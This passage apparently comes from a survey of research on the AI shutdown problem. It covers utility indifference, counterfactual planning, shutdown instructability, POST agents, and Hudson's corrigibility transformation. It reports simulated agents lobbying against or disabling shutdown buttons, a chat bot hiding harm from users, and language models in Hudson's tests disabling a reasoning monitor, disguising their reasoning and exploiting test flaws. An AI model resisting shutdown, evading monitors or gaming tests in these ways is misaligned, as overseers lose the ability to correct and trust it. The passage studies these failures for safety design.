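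His example is a car factory that builds ten cars in each time step, either petrol or electric. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent and an electric car 1. People then learn that petrol cars are harmful, and after six steps they press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and spend what it saves on lobbying, which makes people press the button earlier or later.

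The agent's reward has three stages:

- Before the press, it is R_N.
- In the first step after the press, it is R_S + f_c(x).
- In later steps, it is R_S.

The correction is

f_c(x) = V(R_N; R_N, x) − V(R_S; R_S, x)

Suppose the people press with five steps left, and ignore Holtman's 10% discount per step on later rewards. Petrol cars would have earned 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 and electric cars will earn 50, so f_c is 50 and the agent gets 100 in total. If it had delayed the press by a step, it would have earned 20 from petrol cars and 80 afterwards, which is also 100. Since delaying the press gains nothing and lobbying uses up the resources for one petrol car, the agent doesn't lobby.

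### What the simulation showed

Holtman wrote a simulator that finds the agent's best actions over 25 steps. The agent doesn't learn, because it predicts the future by running an exact copy of its toy world. The simulator could therefore show whether a formula creates a bad incentive, but not whether a trained system would acquire the right one.

He varied how long a single act of lobbying could delay the button press. Without a correction, the agent lobbied even when each attempt delayed the press by only a tenth of a step. When each attempt delayed it by one and a half steps or more, the people never pressed the button. With the correction f_c, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, let the people press the button, and then switched to electric cars, however much lobbying power it had.

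A fixed increase in utility after the button press stopped the agent from lobbying at only one value, as the corrigibility paper's first two theorems imply. The agent stopped lobbying when Holtman raised the value of an electric car after the press from 1 to exactly 2. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

The corrigibility paper's own formula failed in the simulated factory because the agent could predict the press with certainty, which left the average over cases without a press undefined. Holtman had the simulator treat the undefined average as zero, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. He then tried dropping the conditions from both averages. That version started its calculation one step before the press, so it counted the cars built in that step a second time. If the agent had spent the step lobbying for an early press, its nine petrol cars were worth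 18 under R_N and −18 under R_S, and the formula gave it a bonus of 36. Because later rewards are discounted, the agent lobbied for an early press to get the bonus sooner.

He also reproduced the arm that presses the button after a losing bet. In his version, a win doubles the factory's output for one step, while a loss produces no cars and sets off the arm. The agent with the corrigibility paper's formula took the bet at every probability of winning he tried, the lowest being 3 in 10. The agent with f_c took it only at even odds or better, because f_c starts from the actual state of the world, including the lost bet.

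At those odds the agent still built the arm, because it could not bet without the arm and building it used no resources. Strictly, this breaks the requirement not to cause a button press. Holtman expected the problem to disappear if the agent could also bet without the arm and building the arm used up resources.

### What the agent protects and what it neglects

The correction gives the agent a reason to keep R_S intact, even though it plans as if R_S will never apply. The table extends the example, with five steps left after the press. The third column is the amount that f_c subtracts, and the last column is f_c plus what the agent earns under R_S.

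| Before the press, the agent | Forgone under R_N | Subtracted for R_S | f_c | Earned under R_S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Rewrites R_S so that it will keep building petrol cars | 100 | 50 | 50 | −100 | −50 |
| Lets the electric assembly line break | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Rewriting R_S would leave the agent worse off, because f_c subtracts what an agent with the original R_S would earn, and the rewritten agent earns far less. Holtman proved that the agent has an incentive not to rewrite R_S whenever there is some chance of a press and the rewriting would change what it does. In the simulation, the agent avoided changes that would alter its behaviour but did not avoid harmless ones, such as raising the value of an electric car before the press from 1 to 1.5, which was still less than the value of a petrol car.

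When the assembly line breaks, by contrast, the total stays at 100. An agent with the original R_S would have to work with the same broken line, so the amount subtracted falls along with the earnings. This is Theorem 6 of the corrigibility paper in a new setting. Holtman simulated a fault that would disable the electric line at step 10, which the agent could prevent at step 3 by building one car fewer. The agent with f_c didn't prevent it, and after the press it built electric cars until the line failed, then built nothing.

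#### A penalty for losing the ability to comply

To fix this, Holtman added a second correction, g_c, to R_N. It subtracts 10,000 at every step where an agent maximising R_S could no longer earn at least 5 from the current state. The first term of f_c contains the same penalty, so the agent can't avoid it by causing the button to be pressed. With g_c, the agent prevented the fault and still had no reason to lobby.

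The same penalty affected which sub-agent the agent chose. The agent could build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent that obeyed a stop signal or, at the same cost, by one that ignored it. The agent was indifferent between the two with f_c alone, but with g_c it chose the one that obeyed. Still, it sent the stop signal only after the press, and the signal took a step to arrive, so the second line built ten unwanted petrol cars.

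Another option was to multiply f_c by 0.9, which makes the agent care a little about what happens after the press. With this change, the agent also built the line it could stop, but it began to lobby for a delay. Armstrong had found the same trade-off with his small constant ε.

The penalty covers only what R_S measures. If the second line makes petrol engines instead of whole cars, R_S doesn't count its output, and the formula gives the agent no reason to make that line stoppable. Holtman's main answer was that an advanced agent would usually want sub-agents it could redirect, because it couldn't be sure which tasks it would need them for later. He offered no proof of this prediction.

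#### The button

Neither correction gives the agent a reason to protect the button. Holtman simulated actions that press or disable the button and also change the number of cars built in that step. The agent left the button alone when these actions reduced output by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when they raised output by 1%.

Holtman therefore proposed making interference harder. A remote centre run by people could replace the physical button and regularly send the agent signed permission to keep using R_N. The agent's computer would treat a missing message as a button press. To defeat this, the agent would have to crack the encryption or attack the centre. Its incentive to protect its reward function would also give it a reason to protect the code that checks the messages. Holtman suggested penalising the agent for entering a zone around the receiver as well, but he thought the definition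 of the zone might have loopholes.

### What Holtman proved, and what he assumed

Holtman proved that the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of R_N, including the penalty g_c, until the press, and exactly like a maximiser of R_S afterwards. The proof needs three conditions:

- The agent's best actions never change its reward function, and they stop anything else from changing it.
- A reward function gives the same value to the same events, whichever function the agent's computer holds.
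- The rest of the world responds in the same way, whichever function the computer holds.

The first condition fails in a hostile world. Holtman imagined an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring, and a magical cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars for deleting f_c. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, after which it lobbied like an ordinary agent. When any change to its reward function carried a penalty of 10,000, the agent demanded about 5,000 more cars. However, a very large penalty would lead the agent to build elaborate defences against remote dangers such as meteorites. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail, since it would give up two cars to avert even an implausible threat to its reward function.

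Holtman found that dropping the third condition opens a loophole. The agent could build a device that reads the agent's computer and stops the electric line if the function stored there is R_S. The stored function is the combined one, so the device never stops the line. But f_c subtracts the earnings of an imagined agent whose computer holds R_S, and in that calculation the device does stop the line. With five steps left, the amount subtracted falls from 50 to 0, f_c rises to 100, and the agent still earns 50 from electric cars, for a total of 150. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an early press. He called this virtual self-sabotage.

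He repaired the correction by keeping the combined function in the imagined agent's computer and changing only the goal the agent pursues, so the device has nothing to detect. The repaired proof needs only a version of the first condition.

Holtman concluded that the agent meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements and a sixth of his own, that the agent must maintain the equipment it will need for shutdown. He proved that it meets the requirements about behaviour before and after the shutdown button is pressed. The requirements about interference depend on designers ensuring that interference takes resources, and the one about sub-agents depends largely on the prediction that agents will want control over their sub-agents. In a 2020 revision, he added that an agent could meet all six requirements and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

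### Updating the goal through a terminal

A single button with a fixed R_S requires designers to specify a safe shutdown before they start the agent. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaced the button with a terminal through which authorised people can upload a new reward function at any time. The function they upload sits inside a permanent one, which adds a compensation whenever the uploaded function changes from p to i:

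V_p(x) − V_i(x)

Here V_p and V_i are the most utility the agent could still get under each function from the current state. This is Armstrong's 2015 compensation without the random signal. Holtman proved that the agent always acts as if the current function were permanent. If the terminal is suitably shielded, the agent is also indifferent to who or what controls later uploads, and in the car factory example it never lobbied.

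The agent doesn't protect people from their own mistakes. If they decide they prefer petrol cars after all, it will accept that update too. Holtman also listed ways such an agent could still go wrong. It might take the terminal apart for spare parts, give in to bribery or blackmail, or dismantle equipment that its current goal doesn't need.

### Planning in an edited world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman replaced compensation with an agent that learns from the real world but plans in an edited model of it. He called these the learning world and the planning world. At every step, the agent builds a planning world from what it has learned, finds the best plan there, and takes that plan's next action in the real world.

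#### Two worlds for one agent

Suppose an agent makes paperclips and has a terminal through which it receives new reward functions. In its learning world, each action changes the surroundings, including the terminal and the people who use it. The surroundings determine the terminal's next signal, and the agent records both the signals and the surroundings so that it can learn to predict them. The signal and the surroundings determine its next action.

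An accurate planning world would copy this arrangement and add a reward at every step, calculated by the function that the terminal is sending at that moment. Suppose the agent can use a step either to make ten paperclips or to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step whatever happens. Making paperclips gives a reward of 10 now and about 10 in the next step. Entering the new function gives nothing now and 10^10000 in the next step, so the agent seizes the terminal. It would do so even if it had to fight people for it and expected to win only one time in a hundred.

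Holtman's edit redirects the arrows that run from later signals to later rewards, so the signal at the start of the plan determines every reward and later signals have no effect. In this edited world, entering the new function earns 0, and the paperclip function still determines the next step's reward. Making paperclips earns 10, so the agent makes paperclips. When people do upload a new function, the next planning world starts from that function, and the agent pursues it from then on.

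This agent behaves exactly like the one from 2020. The 2020 agent uses compensation to cancel the effect of an update on its total reward, while the edit leaves updates out of the calculation. Holtman preferred the edit because the diagram makes it easy to see that later signals have no effect on the rewards, whereas the earlier version needed dense proofs.

He built a stop button in the same way. The learning world contains a switch that makes the agent do nothing once the button is pressed, and the planning world leaves the switch out. Two other interlocks also work this way. One stops the agent after a set time, and the other stops it if its expected reward exceeds a limit, since a high expected reward may be a sign that the agent has become dangerously powerful.

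Holtman argued that an intelligent agent would not remove these interlocks to collect more reward. The planner is separate from the real machine, and its reward function applies only in the planning world, which has no interlocks to remove. This argument is correct for a machine built to this design, but it doesn't show that training a system to collect reward would produce the design. Holtman thought that systems which plan with an explicit learned model could adopt it naturally, but training other systems to imitate it from scratch could take impractically long.

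#### The recipe

Holtman gave a general procedure for making an agent indifferent to some feature X of its world:

1. Draw the learning world, and include the agent's record of its observations.
2. Draw a planning world that projects the agent's surroundings forward, with a decision at each point where the agent acts and with the rewards that its designers want it to pursue.
3. Find every chain of arrows that leads from a decision through X to a reward, and break it by deleting or redirecting arrows.
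4. Define the agent as one that follows the planning world's best policy in the learning world.

Designers can always break the causal chains. In the extreme case, they can delete every reward, but that makes the agent indifferent to everything and useless. The hard part is choosing which arrows to cut so that the agent still does its job.

#### What the edit costs

Like the workshop robot, this agent can't prepare for a change of goal. In the 2019 simulation, the agent could interrupt production to build a line that made 20 petrol cars per step instead of 10. When this option came up at step 6, just before the press, the agent took it and never used the new line. Planning in the edited world leads to the same waste. Holtman accepted this waste for the sake of safety, because the foresight that would prevent it also gives an ordinary agent a reason to lobby.

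The edit can also lead the agent to expect strange behaviour from people, because their terminal doesn't work in the planning world. In one of Holtman's simulations, the people in such a world ended up physically attacking the agent because they had no other way to correct it. An agent that expects an attack has a reason to prepare for one, and it makes those preparations in the real world. Taylor had raised the same problem, with people resorting to bombs when the button sticks.

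Designers can also edit the people in the planning world. If they give these people powerful weapons or allies that real people lack, the agent will be less willing to start a fight. Holtman warned that this could make the agent with the terminal more dangerous, because of how the people in its planning world already behave.

#### Signals and atoms

The edit makes the agent indifferent to the signal from the terminal but not to the terminal's atoms, which it could turn into paperclips. Holtman proposed building the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent scrap metal and spare parts closer to hand, so that the terminal is never the easiest source of material.

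A stop button has a similar weakness. A paperclip-making agent might threaten to kill people unless they help it, and might predict that the threats will work better if it first blocks access to the button. Holtman called this an indirect incentive. The agent has no reason to try this if, in its model, people always reach the button in time.

Designers could also set a trap for an agent that has learned to break into protected equipment. They would put a button in a separate zone, with a reward for pressing it larger than anything the agent could earn by legitimate work. The penalty for entering this zone is higher than the reward but lower than the penalty for entering the zones around the agent's computer and sensors. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the alarms will enter the trap first and press the button, which shuts it down. It has no reason to disable the shutdown beforehand,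 because the world it plans in doesn't include the shutdown.

Sub-agents remained an open problem. A sub-agent built to maximise paperclips would probably have no stop button, since the main agent gains nothing in the planning world by adding one. The limit on expected reward might stop the main agent before it finished building a powerful sub-agent, but would not stop a sub-agent already running.

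### Reading incentives from a diagram

Holtman's recipe relies on causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, the events around it and its utility as points joined by arrows. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can observe something when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing affects another. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues worked out how to read an agent's incentives from these diagrams. An agent can have a reason to control an event for the sake of its effects only if arrows lead from one of its decisions to the event, and from the event to its utility.

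In a causal diagram of a shutdown problem, arrows lead from the agent's early decisions to the instruction people give, then to whether the agent shuts down, and finally to its utility. An ordinary agent therefore has a reason to influence the instruction. Indifference removes that reason, because the agent plans as if its decisions couldn't affect the instruction.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, used causal diagrams to compare two kinds of indifference. In utility indifference, the method of the corrigibility paper, the agent plans as if people will tell it to continue. In causal indifference, which comes from Taylor's work, it plans for both instructions, to continue and to stop, with fixed weights. The diagram makes the corrigibility paper's formula look better than it is, because the formula still lets the agent manage the news.

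### Three conditions for human control

Removing the agent's reason to influence the instruction doesn't guarantee that the instruction will be good or that the agent can carry it out. Carey and Everitt therefore defined control by the outcome for the person in charge. Their example is a very capable chat bot trained to keep people talking. It can shape the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new window after the user has asked.

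Let H = 0 mean that the human asks for shutdown, S = 0 that the agent and any sub-agents have shut down, and U the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone forced the request to be "shut down", the agent would certainly shut down.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human can see, the expected U from letting the agent carry on is lower than the expected U from shutting it down.
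- Caution: E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down does not leave the human below the neutral level.

Vigilance is a property of the human, so the same program might be instructable with one user and not with another. The expected values in the condition depend on what the agent will actually do, even if the human expects something else. A human who asks for shutdown too often still counts as vigilant.

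Together, the three conditions guarantee that the agent is beneficial, in the sense that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies. The human's expected utility is therefore at least what shutdown would give, and caution ensures that shutdown gives at least 0. Without caution, an agent could make its own shutdown disastrous, in which case a vigilant human might never request it.

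The conditions don't rule out every kind of manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant human would let it continue. Soares and colleagues had asked that the agent not even attempt to manipulate its programmers. Carey and Everitt chose a definition based on behaviour because people can test it without knowing what the agent intends.

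#### A chat bot that stops at the right time

An agent could also shut down whenever it should, without waiting for an instruction. Carey and Everitt called this shutdown alignment and used the chat bot to show why it gives people less control. Suppose half of users gain 1 from a conversation and the other half lose 1. A bot that doesn't manipulate its users and does what they ask continues only with those who gain, so the average gain is 0.5 per user.

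Suppose a bot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It continues with the same users and is also worth 0.5. But if the users came to care only about being obeyed, this bot would be worth −1 to them, and switching it off would be worth 0.

Carey and Everitt proved that an agent that obeys people and ensures their vigilance does at least as well for them as shutdown would, even if their values and behaviour change, provided that the change doesn't undermine their vigilance. They also proved that no other agent has this property for all such changes.

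### What indifference leaves undone

Carey and Everitt credit Soares and colleagues with pointing out that indifferent agents need not preserve equipment that they would use only at shutdown, ensure that they receive the correct instruction, or avoid building sub-agents that ignore it. Their own theorem gives conditions under which utility indifference would nevertheless be enough. It produces a weak form of shutdown instructability, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur, if

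- acting as if people will say "continue" always leaves the human vigilant;
- it also always leaves the agent able to shut down, sub-agents included;
- both instructions have some chance of occurring, whatever the agent does;
- shutdown never leaves the human below the neutral level.

The first two conditions assume away most of the problem. For example, Theorem 6 implies that a utility-indifferent chat bot would delete a program that closes its extra windows after a request to stop, if deleting it made the bot even slightly faster.

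Causal indifference does better here because it also covers the case in which people ask for shutdown. Carey and Everitt proved that it yields full shutdown instructability if some obedient policy exists and the agent's preferred policy is cautious and ensures vigilance. Causal indifference does not assume that both instructions can occur, because its formula forces each instruction in turn.

But the assumption of vigilance remains, and a version of the chat bot example shows how it can fail. Suppose the bot earns 1 for each minute of conversation, and an hour with it does every user serious harm that they don't notice. The bot could spend one minute explaining this, after which they would all ask it to stop.

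| The bot's choice | Earned if people are forced to say "continue" | Earned if people are forced to say "stop" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing about the harm | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Explain the harm | 59 | 0 | 59 |

The bot says nothing. It hasn't tried to influence the request and would obey one at once, but the users don't know they need to make one, so they don't. An explanation would matter to the bot only if it affected the request, and indifference removes that effect from its calculation.

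Holtman concluded that his agent met all of Soares and colleagues' requirements, but Carey and Everitt counted his work among the indifference methods and wrote that no algorithm so far had satisfied all of the criteria. They disagreed partly because they applied different standards. Holtman allowed physical safeguards and predictions about advanced agents to fill the gaps in his formula, and the shorter list of requirements he used doesn't mention informing the people in charge.

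### Making control a constraint

Carey and Everitt's alternative is to require the three conditions directly. The agent maximises the expected value of its ordinary reward, R, but may choose only among policies that satisfy

P(the human is vigilant) = 1,  P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,  E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0

If any policy meets all three conditions, the resulting policy is shutdown instructable by definition. With the users from the last example, the bot could no longer stay silent about the harm, because a policy that leaves them unaware of it fails the vigilance condition. It would have to warn them, stop causing the harm, or shut down. Carey and Everitt point out that the method works only if the agent understands obedience, vigilance and caution.

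The obstacle is that vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility function. Designers who could write down U could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. Carey and Everitt acknowledged that a method that takes U as an input is unsatisfactory, because corrigibility is supposed to protect people when the designers get the utility function wrong. Obedience doesn't refer to U, but it requires the definition of a safe shutdown that Soares and colleagues had only assumed.

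They suggested ways to approximate the conditions without knowing U. To keep people vigilant, designers could train AI advisers to debate the merits of the agent's plans, or use tools that examine a model's internal workings to detect lying. To make an agent cautious, they could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. They also suggested using indifference to remove an agent's incentive to lie, as one safeguard among several. They left to future work the question of how close such methods can come to ensuring vigilance with certainty, as the theorem requires.

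## 2022 to 2026: New proposals that answer the failures of indifference

Designers could use Carey and Everitt's constraint only if they knew the human's true utility function. Other researchers looked for designs that don't require this knowledge but still deal with managing the news, bad bets or neglect of the button. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, began with the more basic question of what an agent must be like to interfere with its shutdown button at all.

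### The assumptions behind interference

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley considers an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. Interfering costs nothing and has no effect on what happens afterwards in either case. Thornley calls a set of possible courses of events, each with its probability, a lottery. An agent "weakly prefers" one lottery to another if it prefers it or is indifferent. He assumes six things:

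- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to judge its present actions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.
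- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: the agent doesn't mind if probability moves between lotteries it is indifferent between.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

Under his First Theorem, an agent that meets all six conditions reliably tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without a press, and reliably tries to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one.

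Suppose the shutdown button has a 0.3 chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 0.01 if the agent tries to prevent a press and 0.99 if it tries to cause one. By Better Chances, an agent that would rather keep running will try to prevent a press, because that gives it the highest chance of staying on, 0.99. The argument doesn't require utilities, and it applies however strong or weak the preference is.

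An agent with no preference about its button would escape the theorem, but the Second Theorem shows that a competent agent will rarely be in that position. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and a further condition, Completeness, which says that the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or ranks them equal. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer. Its trajectory is short if it shuts down early and long if it shuts down late. If each trajectory contains between 0 and 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short one with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, since each short trajectory can rank equal to only one long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one trajectory to the other, so it has a reason to interfere with the button.

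In practice, interfering with the shutdown button takes time and resources, and the Third Theorem addresses whether an agent would do it anyway. Suppose an agent prefers discovering five facts today and five tomorrow to discovering five today and then shutting down, and is patient enough to give up one fact today for two more tomorrow. Then it prefers four today and seven tomorrow to five today followed by a shutdown. Thornley takes this as a sign that the agent would sacrifice some of today's work to prevent a press tomorrow. The more patient the agent, the more it would sacrifice, yet patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

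An agent that leaves its button alone must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. An agent that violated Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead. A trained aversion to touching the button would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, but Thornley doubted that anyone could be confident the aversion was general and strong enough.

Armstrong's indifferent agents violate Option Set Independence. The compensation term makes shutdown worth 10 to the agent when running is worth 10, and 20 when running is worth 20. So whether the agent prefers shutdown to another outcome worth 15 depends on its other options. Thornley saw some promise in this approach but pointed to the failures that Soares and colleagues had found. He chose to violate Completeness instead.

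Two other proposals accept that the agent will want to shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. David Dalrymple suggested in 2022 that a utility function with a time limit would make an agent prefer to shut down after a certain period. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down and making useful work the only way to achieve it. By the First Theorem, an agent with that goal will cause the shutdown button to be pressed whenever it finds a way to do so that is easier than the work.

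### Trajectories that the agent doesn't rank

An agent that violates Completeness has what Thornley calls preferential gaps, which are pairs of options where it weakly prefers neither to the other. Such an agent resembles an indifferent one until one of the options improves. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short trajectory with five facts and a long one with eight. If the long one improves to nine, the agent prefers it and tries to prevent the shutdown. An agent with a gap between the two can still have no preference after the improvement.

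With a gap, designers therefore don't need to provide compensation that changes with the agent's prospects. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent wins the lottery after its designers have built it. An agent with a gap still has no preference for the longer trajectory after such a win.

Thornley proposed in an online post that developers train agents to have a gap between every pair of trajectories of different lengths. He later called the target Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent satisfies it if

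- it lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories in which shutdown comes after different lengths of time, and
- it has a preference between many pairs in which shutdown comes after the same length of time.

Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A POST agent that can determine exactly how long it will run picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

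#### Ignoring the odds of shutdown

Agents in the real world choose between uncertain prospects. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proved that POST and some other conditions together imply a rule for such choices, which he called Neutrality+. Suppose that X and Y leave the same finite set of lengths possible, and write u(X | l) for the expected utility of X if shutdown comes after length l. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

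Σ_l u(X | l) > Σ_l u(Y | l)

Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Since the sum omits the probabilities, the agent gains nothing by changing them.

Suppose the fact-finding agent will shut down either at noon or in the evening. Disabling its shutdown button makes a noon shutdown much less likely but takes as long as discovering one fact.

| Action | Chance of a noon shutdown | Facts if it stops at noon | Facts if it stops in the evening | Expected facts | Sum under Neutrality+ |
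|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 8.5 | 15 |
| Disable it | 0.01 | 4 | 9 | 8.95 | 13 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of facts disables the button, but an agent that follows Neutrality+ does not, because disabling the button means one fewer fact whenever shutdown occurs.

This is close to Taylor's fixed weights, with the time of shutdown replacing the button's two positions, and it has a similar weakness. Hudson objects that the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose a shutdown is ordered for noon and the order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The agent can work as usual and have 5 facts by noon and 10 by evening, or spend part of the morning making equipment for the afternoon and have 4 by noon and 12 by evening. The sums are 15 and 16, so it makes the equipment, although the expected numbers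 of facts are about 5 and 4. The lengths can be weighted unequally, which could prevent this particular mistake, but the weights have to stay fixed while the real odds change, so the agent will sometimes prepare for the wrong case.

#### Rewarding variety

Standard training would give an agent a firm preference for whichever length brings more reward. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a new reward function to counter this. They called it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times in succession without observing or remembering its earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns

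λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length.

Suppose that λ is 0.9, two trajectory lengths are available, and the agent has chosen the long one in all of its first four rounds. In the fifth, the exponent for another long trajectory is 4 − 2 = 2, which multiplies the reward by 0.81. The exponent for a short one is 0 − 2 = −2, which multiplies it by about 1.23. The agent therefore earns more by varying its choices, but if it can't remember them, it can't alternate deliberately, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises this reward over more than one round chooses as randomly as possible between lengths and collects as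 much as possible within each.

Their experiments used simple agents on a single grid. Cullen and colleagues tested whether the behaviour carries over to grids an agent has never seen. They trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of similar situations, and tested it on 1,000 with larger coin values.

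In the results below, usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality measures how evenly it chooses between lengths, from 0 if it always chooses the same length to 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
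| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

Cullen and colleagues had not expected the DReST agents to score higher on usefulness. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids and worse on new ones. The researchers hypothesise that random choices keep an agent from memorising its training grids.

Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could resist shutdown by influencing a human overseer. This option had the higher expected reward, but the alternative, which kept the oversight, was better at each given length. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. The DReST model's behavior therefore looks more like random choice, which would influence the overseer about half the time, than like Neutrality+, which would never do so.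 They left a direct test of whether POST agents go on to satisfy Neutrality+ to later work.

The proposal is meant to protect people when training has given an agent the wrong goals, so it helps only if POST is easier to instil than the right goals. Thornley expects it to be, because developers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasts and so reward the agent accurately. Nobody has yet compared how easy the two are to instil.

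### Two subagents that plan for different buttons

In 2024, building on the causal counterfactual, John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed an agent made of two subagents. One pursues U_N and plans as if the button were fixed in the up position, while the other pursues U_S and plans as if it were fixed down. The two jointly decide what the agent does.

Neither subagent has a reason to influence the button, because each treats the button's position as fixed. The U_N subagent gains nothing from the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, because with the button fixed up, the coin is worth 5 on average with or without the arm. The design also addresses Theorem 6. On the building site, the software that ignores the button is worth 0.01 more to the U_N subagent but 1,001 less to the U_S subagent, so the U_S subagent has a strong reason to object.

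The two subagents can also make a deal that suits the designers, in which the U_S subagent takes control if someone presses the button and the U_N subagent runs the agent if nobody does. Each expects the button to be in the state its own plans require, so it expects to lose nothing by giving up control in the other case.

The agent makes the same bad bets that Taylor found in her own design with the three-sided die. The U_N subagent wants any bet that pays when the button stays up, and the U_S subagent doesn't mind unless its goal counts money, so the agent will accept even when a press is nearly certain. Designers must also choose a rule for settling disagreements between the subagents, instead of choosing weights. The agent does little work if the U_S subagent can block too much, and neglects the shutdown if that subagent can block too little.

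### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson published the corrigibility transformation in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. The method lets the agent refuse to shut down but rewards it for not refusing, rather than making shutdown and running equally valuable. It applies to any change of goal, including shutdown.

It starts by giving the agent a free way to reject any update that its operators send. Every action now has two versions, a₀, which rejects updates, and a₁, which accepts them. An agent that can refuse for nothing has no reason to spend resources on disabling buttons or manipulating operators. Hudson then replaces the agent's goal with one that looks only at the immediate reward for each choice:

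R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a₀) + δ × [1 if i = 1, otherwise 0]

Q(s, a₀) is the total future reward that the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a in state s and rejected updates. The agent receives this amount either way, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts updates.

In the example of the ordinary agent with an off switch, running has a utility of 10, a press has probability 0.3, and disabling the button reduces utility by 1. We take δ to be 0.5.

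| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse to shut down | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone, accept | 7 | 10.5 |
| Disable the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The bonus makes leaving the button alone and accepting an update the best choice instead of the worst. Its size hardly matters, unlike the reward for shutting down in the corrigibility paper, which had to match the value of running. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

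Hudson proves that the transformed agent takes the same actions as the original until an update arrives, provided the rest of the world responds the same way whichever goal the agent has. No other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standards. The agent also accepts an order that interrupts it mid-action.

Hudson says that the transformation, unlike Holtman's balancing term, still works when the agent knows that the transformation and shutdown signals exist. The method can therefore apply to systems that learn without an explicit model of the world. The difference is smaller for Holtman's 2019 paper, in which the state of the world already includes the agent's own reward function. But Holtman's agents still need a planner that can calculate the correction, whereas Hudson suggests training part of a neural network to estimate Q.

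#### Gridworld and language model tests

In Hudson's gridworld, an agent has to cross two tiles that each shut it down 90% of the time. One tile stands for the operators' official channel and the other for an unauthorised one, and each has its own button that disables it. The agent should disable only the unauthorised tile. With the official tile active, the transformed agents accepted its shutdown in 89% of runs in one version of the test and 92% in another, or nearly every time a signal came. None of the other training methods exceeded 10%. Agents that had no way to refuse usually learned to press the button that disabled the official tile.

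Hudson then gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they were told to pass the tests and could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%, while the rate of cheating stayed near 90%. This shows that the models could follow a description of the goal. Hudson expects training to instil the goal more robustly but has not tested this on language models.

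#### What the transformation leaves open

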